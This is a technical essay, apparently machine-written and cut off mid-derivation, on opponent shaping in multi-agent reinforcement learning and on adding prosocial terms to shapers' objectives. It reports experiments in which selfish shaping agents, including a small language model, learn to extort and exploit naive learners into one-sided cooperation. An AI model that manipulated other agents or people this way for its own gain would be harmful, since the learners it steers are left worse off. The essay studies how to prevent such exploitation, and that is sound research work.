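# Prosocial objective terms for agents that shape other learners

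## How an agent shapes a learner, and what happens when it cares only for itself

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. Most learning agents treat the others as a fixed part of that environment. An agent called the shaper instead takes into account that another agent, the learner, is also learning, and chooses its behaviour now to influence what the learner does later. Despite the name, opponent shaping also applies to games in which both sides can gain, which are the games that matter here.

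In the standard methods, the shaper maximizes only its own payoff. A prosocial term makes the objective also depend on the learner's payoff. In the simplest case, the shaper maximizes $u_s + w\,u_l$, where $u_s$ is its own payoff, $u_l$ is the learner's, and the weight $w$ sets how much the learner's payoff counts. The shaper's behavior when $w$ is zero determines what the prosocial term has to correct.

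### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of a repeated game, the shaper and the learner simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives the shaper's payoff first and the learner's second. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the same payoffs in experiments with language models.

| | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
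| Shaper cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Shaper defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Two agents that each act on this both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The baseline payoff is what each agent would get without shaping, here 1. The surplus is the total payoff minus the two baseline payoffs. Mutual cooperation yields a total of 6, so the surplus is 4. If the shaper always defects against a learner that always cooperates, the shaper gets 4 and the learner gets 0, so the surplus is 2. Shaping can therefore raise the total payoff while leaving the learner worse off than it would be without shaping.

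Shaping usually targets a naive learner. The learner has a policy with parameters $\theta_l$ (in this game, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible previous round) and a value $V_l(\theta_s, \theta_l)$, its expected payoff given both policies. After each batch of play, it treats the shaper's parameters $\theta_s$ as fixed and raises its own value by updating its parameters to $\theta_l + \eta \nabla_l V_l$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

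### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. A LOLA agent maximizes the value it will have after the learner's next step:

$$V_s(\theta_s,\; \theta_l + \eta \nabla_l V_l).$$

For small steps this is roughly $V_s + \eta\,(\nabla_l V_l)^T \nabla_l V_s$. Foerster and colleagues differentiate it with respect to $\theta_s$, holding $\nabla_l V_s$ constant as a simplification, and get the direction in which the shaper moves:

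$$\nabla_s V_s \;+\; \eta\,(\nabla_l V_s)^T\, \nabla_s \nabla_l V_l.$$

The first part is what a naive learner would do. The second part multiplies two quantities: how much the shaper gains when the learner's parameters change, and how far the shaper can redirect the learner's gradient by changing its own policy.

A small calculation with the running payoffs, which is not in the LOLA paper, makes the second part concrete. Suppose the shaper cooperates with probability $a$ after the learner has cooperated and with probability $b$ after it has defected, while the learner cooperates in each round with probability $q$. Leaving the first round aside, the shaper's overall rate of cooperation is $p = b + (a-b)q$, and the average payoffs are

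$$V_l = 1 + 3p - q, \qquad V_s = 1 + 3q - p.$$

The learner's gradient in $q$ is $3(a-b) - 1$. If the shaper ignores what the learner does, $a$ equals $b$, the gradient is $-1$, and the learner drifts towards defection however often the shaper cooperates. Once $a - b$ exceeds one third, the learner drifts towards cooperation. LOLA's second part is $3\eta\,(3 - (a-b))$ for $a$ and the negative of that for $b$, so it always pushes the shaper to reward cooperation more and defection less. At its limit, this push leads to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The first part opposes the push on $a$ with $-q$, because the shaper immediately loses a point each time it cooperates.

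The same arithmetic shows why shaping is not inherently good or bad. With tit-for-tat ($a = 1$, $b = 0$), the learner moves to full cooperation and both agents get 3. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$, the learner also moves to full cooperation, but more slowly, and then it gets 1.2 while the shaper gets 3.6.

In practice, LOLA has exploited other learners only mildly. Foerster and colleagues tested it in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives $-1$ each and mutual defection $-2$ (the numbers do not convert exactly to the running table). Two naive learners averaged $-1.98$. Two LOLA agents averaged $-1.06$, and in 81% of runs they behaved as tit-for-tat prescribes. When one LOLA agent met one naive learner, the LOLA agent got $-1.28$ and the naive learner got $-1.54$, which was still better than mutual defection.

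### Shaping over many updates

LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead, and it needs the learner's update rule and a way to differentiate through it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both restrictions with a method called M-FOS, which treats the learner's whole training as a game of its own, the meta-game. One move in the meta-game is a full episode of the underlying game. The shaper observes the policies from the last episode (or, in larger games, a record of play), picks its policy for the next one, and collects that episode's payoff. The learner then updates, and the cycle repeats (100 times in the matrix games). A general-purpose optimizer adjusts the shaper to raise its total payoff across all those episodes, so the shaper can accept early losses to make the learner more useful to it later.

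Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified the design in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. The memory persists across the episodes of a trial, so the shaper can follow how the learner's play changes from one update to the next. The shaper's parameters change only at the end of the trial, to increase $\bar J = \sum_e J_e$, the sum of its own episode payoffs.

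Looking further ahead made the shapers more successful and often much harsher. On LOLA's payoff scale, M-FOS averaged $-0.51$ against a naive learner and left the learner at $-2.14$, worse than mutual defection. Lu and colleagues report that the shaper begins with something like tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates enough, then alternates between a grudging policy and plain defection, so that the learner's policy swings back and forth and never settles on a good reply. They attribute this result to the learner's slowness, because one gradient step does not reach the best response. When they let the learner see the shaper's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps to respond, M-FOS still got $-0.71$, better than the $-1$ of mutual cooperation.

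The severity also depended on the optimizer. The figures of $-0.51$ and $-2.14$ come from training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. When Lu and colleagues trained the same method with a genetic algorithm, the shaper got $-0.745$ and the learner got $-1.69$, which is above the payoff for mutual defection. The learner did better because the genetic algorithm was less effective at optimizing the same objective.

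Khan and colleagues found that their purely selfish shaper, SHAPER, exploited the learner in one game and benefited it in another. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a small grid and lose two points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. SHAPER averaged 4.63 per episode there, and its naive learner $-3.35$. In a larger spatial version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER got 22.44 and the learner 21.49, roughly triple the learner's payoff without shaping, since the baselines got between about 5.6 and 7. Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game a poor test of shaping because simple strategies suffice, so the exploitation there may be weak evidence about harder environments. Still, the two results show that the same objective can harm or help the learner, depending on the game and the opportunities it gives the shaper.

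### What theory guarantees against a competent learner

Game theorists have studied how much one player, the optimizer, can earn against a no-regret learner, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimizer can earn by committing to one fixed, possibly randomized, strategy when the learner plays its best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that the optimizer can bring its average payoff as close to this value as it likes. It essentially repeats the committed strategy, and the learner must drift towards the best reply to avoid regret. The proof assumes that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, showed that without this knowledge no method works against every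 no-regret learner, even if the optimizer has narrowed the learner's payoffs down to two candidates. Knowing something about the update rule can restore the result, for instance when the learner has two actions and is known to raise its payoff at every step. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample showing that the guarantee can also fail against two learners.

In the running example, the outcome depends on whether the learner chooses single moves or a policy for a whole episode. If it chooses single moves, defection is always one point better, so a no-regret learner defects in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The Stackelberg value is then 1, and the shaper can extract nothing. If the learner chooses a policy for a whole episode, the shaper can commit to $b = 0$ and an $a$ just above one third, which makes constant cooperation the learner's best reply. The shaper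 then averages almost 3.67 and the learner barely more than 1, the kind of split game theorists call extortion. A no-regret learner can't average less than 1 in the long run, because constant defection would have given it at least 1 in every round. As long as the learner averages at least 1, the payoff table limits the shaper to 3.67.

### Exploitation of a language model

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted SHAPER to language models as ShapeLLM, and used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, as both shaper and learner. Each agent received a description of the game and the last round's moves, and replied with a single token for cooperate or defect. The learner updated its parameters with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, and it updated only after a trial of five episodes. After training, each pair played 100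 more games.

Two naive learners ended at 1.00 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper got 3.96 a round and the learner got 0.10, averaged over five random seeds. The surplus, meaning the rise in their combined payoff, was 2.06. The shaper gained 2.96, which is the whole surplus plus the 0.90 that the learner lost.

During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually. Learners that started out mostly cooperative or mostly defecting fared no better, ending between 0.01 and 0.07, though the shaper had to encourage the initially defecting ones for longer. The effect came from training across the other agent's updates, not from extra information alone. In a control run, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a summary of the episode's earlier moves but trained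 it in the ordinary way, and both learners stayed at 1.00.

A no-regret learner choosing among episode policies could not have stayed at 0.10, since constant defection would have given it ten times that payoff. The result therefore reflects the learner as much as the shaper. A probable explanation, which Lu and colleagues gave for M-FOS, is that a learner improving by small local steps can end up far from its best reply. It is not yet known how far the result extends to stronger systems. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one model of about two billion parameters, in games with two moves and no conversation, and the learner could not notice that the other agent was shaping it. They also tested shapers with a changed reward, but the figures above are for a shaper that maximized its own payoff.

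### When selfish shapers cooperate

Exploitation is half of the record. Several experiments with equally selfish shapers ended in higher total payoffs or outright cooperation, and the reasons differ.

In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested shapers in groups of three to five players on four social dilemmas. A single SHAPER agent among naive learners usually raised the group's total payoff above what naive learners reached on their own, though the gains shrank as groups grew. But the shaper exploited the others in every three-player game, and across the games it scored either about the same as its co-players or far higher. The total also rises under exploitation in the running example, where one-sided exploitation doubles it from 2 to 4.

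In their runs with several shapers, even the gain in the total was fragile. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when shapers were the majority, because they over-exploited the few naive learners left. In the Snowdrift game, where one player can clear the road for everyone, more shapers raised the total, but apparently not through restraint, since they coordinated on which naive learner would do the shovelling.

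Cooperation is more equal when shapers face each other. Two M-FOS agents each scored $-1.01$ in the prisoner's dilemma, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation, and their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent with naive learners and then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, because training two shapers independently from scratch is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point.

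*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of why this works. Its agents are sequence models, networks that predict and act from the full history of an episode, and they can adapt to a co-player within 100 rounds without changing their parameters. In training, each agent spent half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a simple fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which it faced. The agents converged to cooperation across ten seeds.

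Weis and colleagues then studied the process in stages. An agent that had trained only against the random strategies learned to work out its co-player's strategy during the episode and respond well to it. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, using its readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. Finally, they let two such extortionists play and learn together. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then in the parameters, until both cooperated. No agent in this sequence cares about the other's payoff, and each extortionist gives way because the other can make defection less rewarding.

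The agents collapsed into mutual defection when they knew from the start whom they were facing, and so had no need to infer it, or when they trained only with each other. Mutual shaping can also go badly wrong in Chicken, a game where two players drive at each other and a crash gives each a reward of $-100$. Lu and colleagues found that a pair of LOLA agents averaged $-85.96$, because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve. Two M-FOS agents averaged $-0.01$ in the same game.

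Peaceful outcomes between shapers therefore depend on a rough balance of power, and on training that lets each side discover the other's power. The frozen agent in the second step of Weis and colleagues' experiment had no such power. It could adapt within an episode but could not change how it adapted, and the shaper extorted it. The naive learners that faced M-FOS and ShapeLLM were in the same position. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article on M-FOS, concludes that when diverse learners face a strong shaper, "equitable cooperation has to be ensured exogenously", that is, from outside the interaction.

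## The prosocial terms and how they enter the shaping update

A prosocial term can lead the shaping agent to treat the learner fairly even if the learner can't retaliate. Researchers have mostly used three such terms: welfare-sharing, social value orientation and inequity aversion. Each defines good treatment of the learner differently, and the differences appear even in a single round of the game used as the running example.

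### Welfare-sharing

The shaper maximizes $u_s + w\,u_l$. This objective equals $3+3w$ under mutual cooperation, $4w$ when only the shaper cooperates, $4$ when only the learner cooperates, and $1+w$ under mutual defection. Whatever the learner does, switching from defection to cooperation changes the shaper's objective by $3w-1$. In any single round, the objective is therefore higher if the shaper defects when $w < 1/3$ and if it cooperates when $w > 1/3$, even with a learner that always defects.

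Welfare-sharing doesn't account for how payoffs are divided. At $w=1$, 4 points for the shaper and none for the learner count the same as the reverse. The effect of the weight also depends on the units of the learner's payoffs. Doubling those payoffs has the same effect as doubling $w$, although adding a constant to them changes no decision. A weight of 0.5 therefore means little until someone has decided how a point for the learner compares with a point for the shaper.

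### Social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) comes from social psychology, where it describes how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. The linear version expresses the weight as an angle $\theta$, and the shaper maximizes

$$r_s\cos\theta + r_l\sin\theta,$$

where $r_s$ and $r_l$ are the two rewards. At 0° only the shaper's reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the learner's counts. Dividing by $\cos\theta$ gives welfare-sharing with $w=\tan\theta$, so the threshold of one third corresponds to about 18.4°. The two forms lead to the same choices. They can still train differently, because the cosine shrinks the shaper's own reward and with it the size of each learning step.

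McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle as a target instead. Their agents compute a reward angle from what everyone has received, which for two agents is $\arctan(r_l/r_s)$, and pay a penalty for missing the target $\theta^*$:

$$r_s - k\,\bigl|\theta^* - \arctan(r_l/r_s)\bigr|.$$

The coefficient $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. (McKee and colleagues write it as $w$, which would clash with the weight on the learner's payoff.)

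With a target of 45°, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet the target exactly, because payoffs of 3 each and 1 each have the same ratio. As McKee and colleagues note, the angle does not depend on the payoffs' scale. Only the shaper's own reward makes mutual cooperation preferable to mutual defection. When one agent cooperates and the other defects, the angle is 45° (0.785 radians) off target. The shaper prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when $k$ exceeds about 1.27, but no value of $k$ makes it cooperate with a defector.

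The angle also depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. In the exploitative M-FOS result on LOLA's scale, the shaper averaged $-0.51$ and the learner $-2.14$. The ratio of the learner's payoff to the shaper's is 4.2, which gives an angle of 77°. With positive payoffs, a very generous shaper would produce the same angle. Anyone using this version with negative payoffs has to shift them first, and the choice of shift changes what counts as a fair split.

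### Inequity aversion

The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them differently depending on which side they are on. For two agents the objective is

$$r_s - \alpha\max(r_l - r_s,\,0) - \beta\max(r_s - r_l,\,0).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ scales the penalty when the shaper earns less than the other agent, and $\beta$ scales it when the shaper earns more. With more than two agents, each penalty is an average over the others. In the running game, mutual cooperation gives the shaper 3 and mutual defection gives it 1, with no penalty because the payoffs are equal. Cooperating alone gives $-4\alpha$, and exploiting a cooperator gives $4-4\beta$. The shaper therefore prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation when $\beta$ exceeds one quarter.

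Rearranging the formula shows that when an inequity-averse shaper is ahead, its objective equals $(1-\beta)r_s + \beta r_l$, which is welfare-sharing with a weight of $\beta/(1-\beta)$. When it is behind, its objective equals $(1+\alpha)r_s - \alpha r_l$. The learner's payoff then has a negative weight, so the shaper benefits from reducing it.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) observed the effects of both kinds of inequity aversion in small test games. Agents averse to being ahead gave away apples even when this could only lower their own reward. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

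The table compares the terms at moderate settings: $w=0.5$ for welfare-sharing, 45° for both versions of SVO, $k=2$ for the angle penalty, and $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ for inequity aversion.

| Who cooperates | Payoffs (shaper, learner) | Welfare-sharing | Linear SVO | Angle penalty | Inequity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 4.5 | 4.24 | 3 | 3 |
| Shaper only | 0, 4 | 2 | 2.83 | −1.57 | −4 |
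| Learner only | 4, 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.43 | 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation ranks first in every column. When the learner defects, the shaper still prefers to cooperate under welfare-sharing and linear SVO, but prefers to defect too under the angle penalty and inequity aversion.

### Smoothing rewards over time

In games that unfold over many steps, agents rarely receive rewards at the same moment, so comparing them step by step would show inequality everywhere. Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing running totals that fade with time. Each agent $j$ has a smoothed reward

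$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a setting that controls how fast past rewards fade. The agent's own reward enters the objective as before, but the two penalties now use the smoothed rewards, which every agent can observe.

Smoothing rewards over time helps distinguish turn-taking from exploitation. Suppose $\gamma\lambda=0.9$. If two agents take turns earning 4 points while the other earns none, the gap between their smoothed rewards settles at about 2.1 in favor of whichever agent just scored. If the same agent earns the 4 points every round, the gap grows toward 40.

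The coefficients therefore can't be interpreted without the fading rate. In a sweep, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$. In the running game without smoothing, this $\beta$ would barely restrain a shaper, because exploitation would still be worth 3.8, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. With $\gamma\lambda=0.9$, the same $\beta$ takes 2 points off each round of steady exploitation, which leaves 2. With this $\beta$, steady exploitation is worth less than mutual cooperation once $\gamma\lambda$ exceeds 0.8.

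Hughes and colleagues tested the method on groups of five agents, all ordinary learners, in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the group picks too many. Agents could also fine one another, which reduced the fining agent's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Aversion to being ahead worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents took on the cleaning. Aversion to being behind didn't help there, but in Harvest a single agent with it could restrain the others by fining them, although the fines used up much of the group's reward.

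A high $\alpha$ also discourages a shaper from accepting early losses. With $\alpha=5$ and no smoothing, one round of cooperating with a defector scores $-20$, while defecting scores 1, so the shaper has a strong reason never to accept such losses, even if they would lead to cooperation that benefits both agents.

### Putting welfare-sharing into LOLA

The derivation that follows is not in the published papers. It applies LOLA's own steps to a shaper that maximizes $V_s + wV_l$. Write $g=\nabla_l V_l$ for the learner's gradient, so that the learner's next step is $\eta g$. The shaper then maximizes

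$$V_s(\theta_s,\theta_l+\eta g) + w\,V_l(\theta_s,\theta_l+\eta g).$$

The selfish half expands as it does in ordinary LOLA. For small steps, the learner's own value after its step is $V_l+\eta\,g^Tg$, so the prosocial half adds

$$w\,V_l + w\,\eta\,|g|^2.$$

The quantity $wV_l$ gives the shaper a reason to raise the learner's payoff at the learner's current policy, which can be called direct kindness. The quantity $w\eta|g|^2$ gives it a reason to make the learner's gradient steep, because a learner that climbs its gradient gains more from one step on a steep slope. Differentiating with respect to the shaper's parameters gives

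$$w\,\nabla_s V_l + 2w\,\eta\, g^T\,\nabla_s\nabla_l V_l.$$

The convention of Foerster and colleagues, who hold constant the gradient that multiplies the learner's step, changes the factor of 2. In the selfish case it drops the term $\eta\,g^T\nabla_s\nabla_l V_s$. With the prosocial objective, the multiplying gradient is $\nabla_l V_s + wg$, so the convention also drops one of the two equal contributions to the derivative of $|g|^2$. What remains is

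$$\nabla_s V_s + w\,\nabla_s V_l + \eta\,(\nabla_l V_s + w\,g)^T\,\nabla_s\nabla_l V_l.$$

Not all later methods follow the convention. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) keeps the dropped term because its convergence results rely on it. *COLA* (2022) distinguishes "Taylor LOLA", which uses the small-step approximation, from "exact LOLA", which directly differentiates the value after the learner's step. The strength of the prosocial push from a given $w$ can therefore depend on the implementation.

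In the running example, the shaper cooperates with probability $a$ after cooperation and $b$ after defection, and the learner's gradient is $3(a-b)-1$. Under the LOLA convention, the steepness part adds $3w\eta\,(3(a-b)-1)$ to the push on $a$ and subtracts the same amount from the push on $b$. If the shaper plays tit-for-tat, the steepness part adds $6w\eta$ to a selfish push of $6\eta$ on $a$. But if the shaper ignores what the learner does, so that $a=b$, the steepness part subtracts $3w\eta$ from a selfish push of $9\eta$. The learner is then drifting towards defection, and one step of drift benefits it most when defection pays well, so a shaper that cares about the learner but looks only one step ahead has less reason than a selfish one to teach it to cooperate.

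Direct kindness can undo the teaching altogether. This happens, for example, when $w=1$, $\eta=0.1$, the learner always defects, and the shaper has $a=b$. The learner's defection triggers only $b$, so direct kindness raises $b$ and does not change $a$. The full update raises $b$ at a rate of 1.4 and $a$ at 0.6. The shaper becomes more generous to defection than to cooperation, and the learner keeps defecting. A selfish LOLA agent in the same position raises $a$ and lowers $b$.

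### When the learner has settled

Once the learner reaches a policy where $g=0$, the steepness part vanishes, and so does its derivative. Exact differentiation gives the same result, since the learner takes no step and its gradient is still zero. Only direct kindness is left in the prosocial part of the update.

The selfish shaping part need not vanish when the learner gains nothing from changing its policy, because the shaper may still gain from that change. Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with two riders on a tandem who face opposite ways. They pedal with forces $x$ and $y$, and their losses are $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$. When $x+y=1$, neither rider can reduce their own loss by changing only their own force. A LOLA agent still pedals harder because it expects the other rider to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. When both riders do this, both end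 up worse off.

If one LOLA rider puts a weight $w$ on the other's loss, then at $x+y=1$ the selfish shaping term pushes that rider to pedal harder with strength $4\eta$, while the term for the other's loss pushes it to ease off with strength $2w$. Any weight above $2\eta$ reverses the net push, and since $\eta$ is usually small, even a small weight is enough. The learner benefits only because the shaper treats it better, and not because the shaper guides what it learns.

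Looking further ahead does not fully remove the problem. By the envelope theorem, if the learner is at a local best policy and readjusts after each small change by the shaper, the readjustment adds almost nothing to the learner's own payoff. The shaper therefore generally has to make a large change to help a settled learner by shaping it. In the running game, mutual defection gives the learner 1 and tit-for-tat eventually gives it 3, but a shaper that starts by always defecting gets the learner to move only once $a-b$ exceeds one third. Smaller steps towards that point bring the learner no benefit that would show up in a local gradient.

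The weight can vary. In Advantage Alignment, a shaping method, the weight on the other agent's advantage depends on how well the shaper has done in past play. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) restates the method's formula.

### Adding the term to a whole learning run

Model-free shapers such as M-FOS and ShapeLLM need no expansion. The designer adds the learner's payoff to the return that the shaper already maximizes:

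$$\bar J = \sum_e \bigl(J_{s,e} + w\,J_{l,e}\bigr),$$

where $J_{s,e}$ and $J_{l,e}$ are the two payoffs in episode $e$. If harsh play early on leads the learner to a better policy, the learner's later payoffs count in favour of it. If early generosity leads into exploitation, the later losses count against it. The shaper can also try out large changes of policy, though nothing guarantees that its optimizer will find the ones that help the learner.

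Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the return within one episode, so an ordinary learner with a prosocial reward counts the other agent's payoff only until that episode ends. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) gives otherwise naive learners an extra reward for reciprocity within each episode. This reward substitutes for the effects across episodes that M-FOS counts directly.

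The model-free version does need information about the learner's payoffs. In a matrix game the shaper can work them out from the moves, but elsewhere someone has to supply or estimate them. Training may also need new settings. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that predicting returns over a whole trial made their shapers unstable, because the initial prediction errors dominated the policy update. They reduced the influence of those errors 20 times more for a shaper with a raised reward for mutual cooperation than for the selfish shaper in their main prisoner's dilemma experiment. Adding $w\,u_l$ also raises the returns, so it could well need similar adjustments.

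### When the learner's payoff counts

The designer still has to choose the period over which the learner's payoff counts, and this choice can matter as much as the weight. Two shaping plans over five episodes, with invented but feasible payoffs, illustrate this. Under the strict plan, the shaper answers defection with defection until the learner changes, and then both cooperate. Under the luring plan, the shaper tolerates defection at first, wins the learner's cooperation, and then exploits it more and more.

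| Average payoff in episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict plan, learner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Strict plan, shaper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Luring plan, learner | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Luring plan, shaper | 0 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 4 | 14 |

The luring plan is better for the learner if only the next step is scored, which here is the first episode, by 4 to 1. The strict plan is better at the end of learning, by 3 to 0. Summed over all five episodes, the luring plan is better by 10 to 9. If each plan continued for five more episodes at its final payoffs, the learner's total would rise to 24 under the strict plan and stay at 10 under the luring plan.

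These differences affect which plan the shaper prefers. With the five-episode sum, it prefers the luring plan at every positive weight, because that plan gives both agents a higher total. If the learner's final payoff, multiplied by five, replaces the sum, the shaper prefers the strict plan once $w$ exceeds one third. With the ten-episode sum, it does so once $w$ exceeds about 0.71.

The effect of inequity aversion also depends on whether the designer compares payoffs in each episode or only in total. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the luring plan scores 6 when the penalties apply in each episode, less than the strict plan's 9. When they apply only to the totals, it scores 12, because the 4 points that the shaper gave up at the start offset half of what it took later. The smoothed rewards of Hughes and colleagues fall between these two, since earlier sacrifices count for less as time passes.

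LOLA's lookahead is closest to scoring the next step. Its value functions cover all future rounds but are computed as if the learner would update only once. Scoring only the end of learning ignores earlier returns, so the shaper could exploit the learner throughout and become generous in the last episode. The sum over learning seems the best default, provided it extends long enough after the learner's policy has settled. If the learner will keep using that policy after training ends, the objective should also include an estimate of what the learner will earn from it.

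### What researchers have tested with a shaper

Garcia Segura and colleagues come closest to testing welfare-sharing in a model-free shaper against a selfish naive learner. They considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs ($w=1$) and report that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. The single-round calculation predicts this equilibrium, since at $w=1$ the shaper prefers to cooperate whatever the learner does. They give no payoffs from training.

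They then trained a shaper that got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, with its other payoffs unchanged. All five runs reached mutual cooperation, and the learner averaged 2.86, compared with 1.00 when two naive learners played each other. The 6 points equal the sum of both players' payoffs for mutual cooperation, but the shaper's reward does not include the learner's payoff in the other three outcomes, so the shaper still does better by defecting against a defector. The experiment shows that changing the shaper's reward can make shaping benefit the learner, but it does not test a constant weight on the learner's payoff.

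*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a prosocial term to gradient-based shaping by adding a weighted copy of the other agent's loss to each agent's own. Both agents update with Stable Opponent Shaping (Letcher and colleagues), which scales down the shaping part of the update where it would prevent convergence. In Stag Hunt, where hunting together gives each agent 4 but hunting alone is safer, agents with both weights at 1 got 3.89 each, while selfish LOLA agents got 0.90 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with the added term reached the same mutual cooperation as selfish LOLA agents, but sooner.

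We can infer little about a selfish learner from these gains, because those runs didn't include one. With both weights at 1, the two agents minimize the same total, and each predicts that the other will do so. Qiao and colleagues did test a version with adjustable weights against selfish agents, including LOLA, which exploited it in the tandem game. They did not test it against a naive learner, the case the derivation above describes.

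The evidence for the angle penalty and for inequity aversion comes from ordinary learners, which don't plan for how their behaviour will affect another agent's updates. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents with the angle penalty, drawing five at a time to play. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained agents in the Coin Game against copies of themselves. Agents with a target of 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone, while those with a target of 0° never did. People who later played with the agents rated the 45° agents as much warmer. Neither term appears to have been tested in a comparable way with a shaper.

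The results may not carry over to shapers even if the formulas do. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalty, its benefit disappeared. They conclude that the penalty works largely by giving short-sighted learners immediate negative feedback for behaviour that would hurt the group later. A model-free shaper has less need of this feedback because it already accounts for later effects on its own reward. The penalty would change how strongly the shaper avoids earning more than others, and the experiments with ordinary learners do not isolate that effect.

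## Why a constant weight can leave the shaper exploited, and what conditional weights change

Garcia Segura and colleagues considered two altered rewards for their language-model shaper, which had opposite effects. The summed reward moved the game's equilibrium to one in which the learner exploits the shaper, though they mention this only in a footnote and do not describe play in training. Raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6 led both agents to cooperate. The shaper then averaged 5.88 on its altered scale and the learner averaged 2.86. These scores imply that both agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and that in nearly all the others the shaper defected while the learner cooperated. On the original scale, the shaper averaged about 3.04.

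The raised payoff benefited the learner without leaving the shaper exploited. The outcomes differ because the rewards differ in how much the shaper loses by punishing the learner.

### What punishment costs a shaper that cares

Suppose the learner defects and the shaper either tolerates this by cooperating or punishes it by defecting too. With weight $w$, the shaper scores $4w$ if it tolerates the defection and $1+w$ if it punishes it, so it scores $3w-1$ less in each round of punishment. If the punishment works, both agents then cooperate and the shaper scores $3+3w$, $3-w$ more than by tolerating defection.

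| Weight $w$ | Cost of a round of punishment | Gain from a round of restored cooperation | Rounds of cooperation that repay one of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | never repaid |

A selfish shaper gains a point by punishing. At $w=0.5$ punishing slightly lowers the shaper's objective, and at $w=1$ it takes a full round of restored cooperation to make up for each round of punishment. Raising the weight makes punishment worse for the shaper because the learner's loss counts for more. It also shrinks the reward for success, because being exploited lowers the shaper's objective by less.

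The size of these losses matters when the horizon is short, as in ShapeLLM's trials of five 20-round episodes. Suppose a learner defects until one of its updates between episodes and cooperates from then on. At $w=0.5$, punishing for four episodes loses the shaper 40 compared with tolerating defection, and the one remaining episode of cooperation gains it 50, so punishment is worthwhile even if the learner changes only at its last update. At $w=1$, punishing for two episodes loses 80 and gains 120, but punishing for three loses 120 and gains only 80. At this weight, the shaper does better within the trial by tolerating defection unless the learner starts cooperating within two updates.

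A shaper that counts the whole learning run should still punish at $w=1$. In the simplified game used earlier, where $p$ and $q$ are the shaper's and the learner's rates of cooperation, the objective is

$$(1+w) + (3w-1)\,p + (3-w)\,q,$$

so the same two numbers reappear as the value of each agent's cooperation. Let the shaper always cooperate after cooperation and forgive a defection with probability $b$. The learner, starting from constant defection, then raises its rate of cooperation by $\eta(2-3b)$ per update, where $\eta$ is its step size. Summed over the time this takes, the shaper's shortfall compared with full cooperation is

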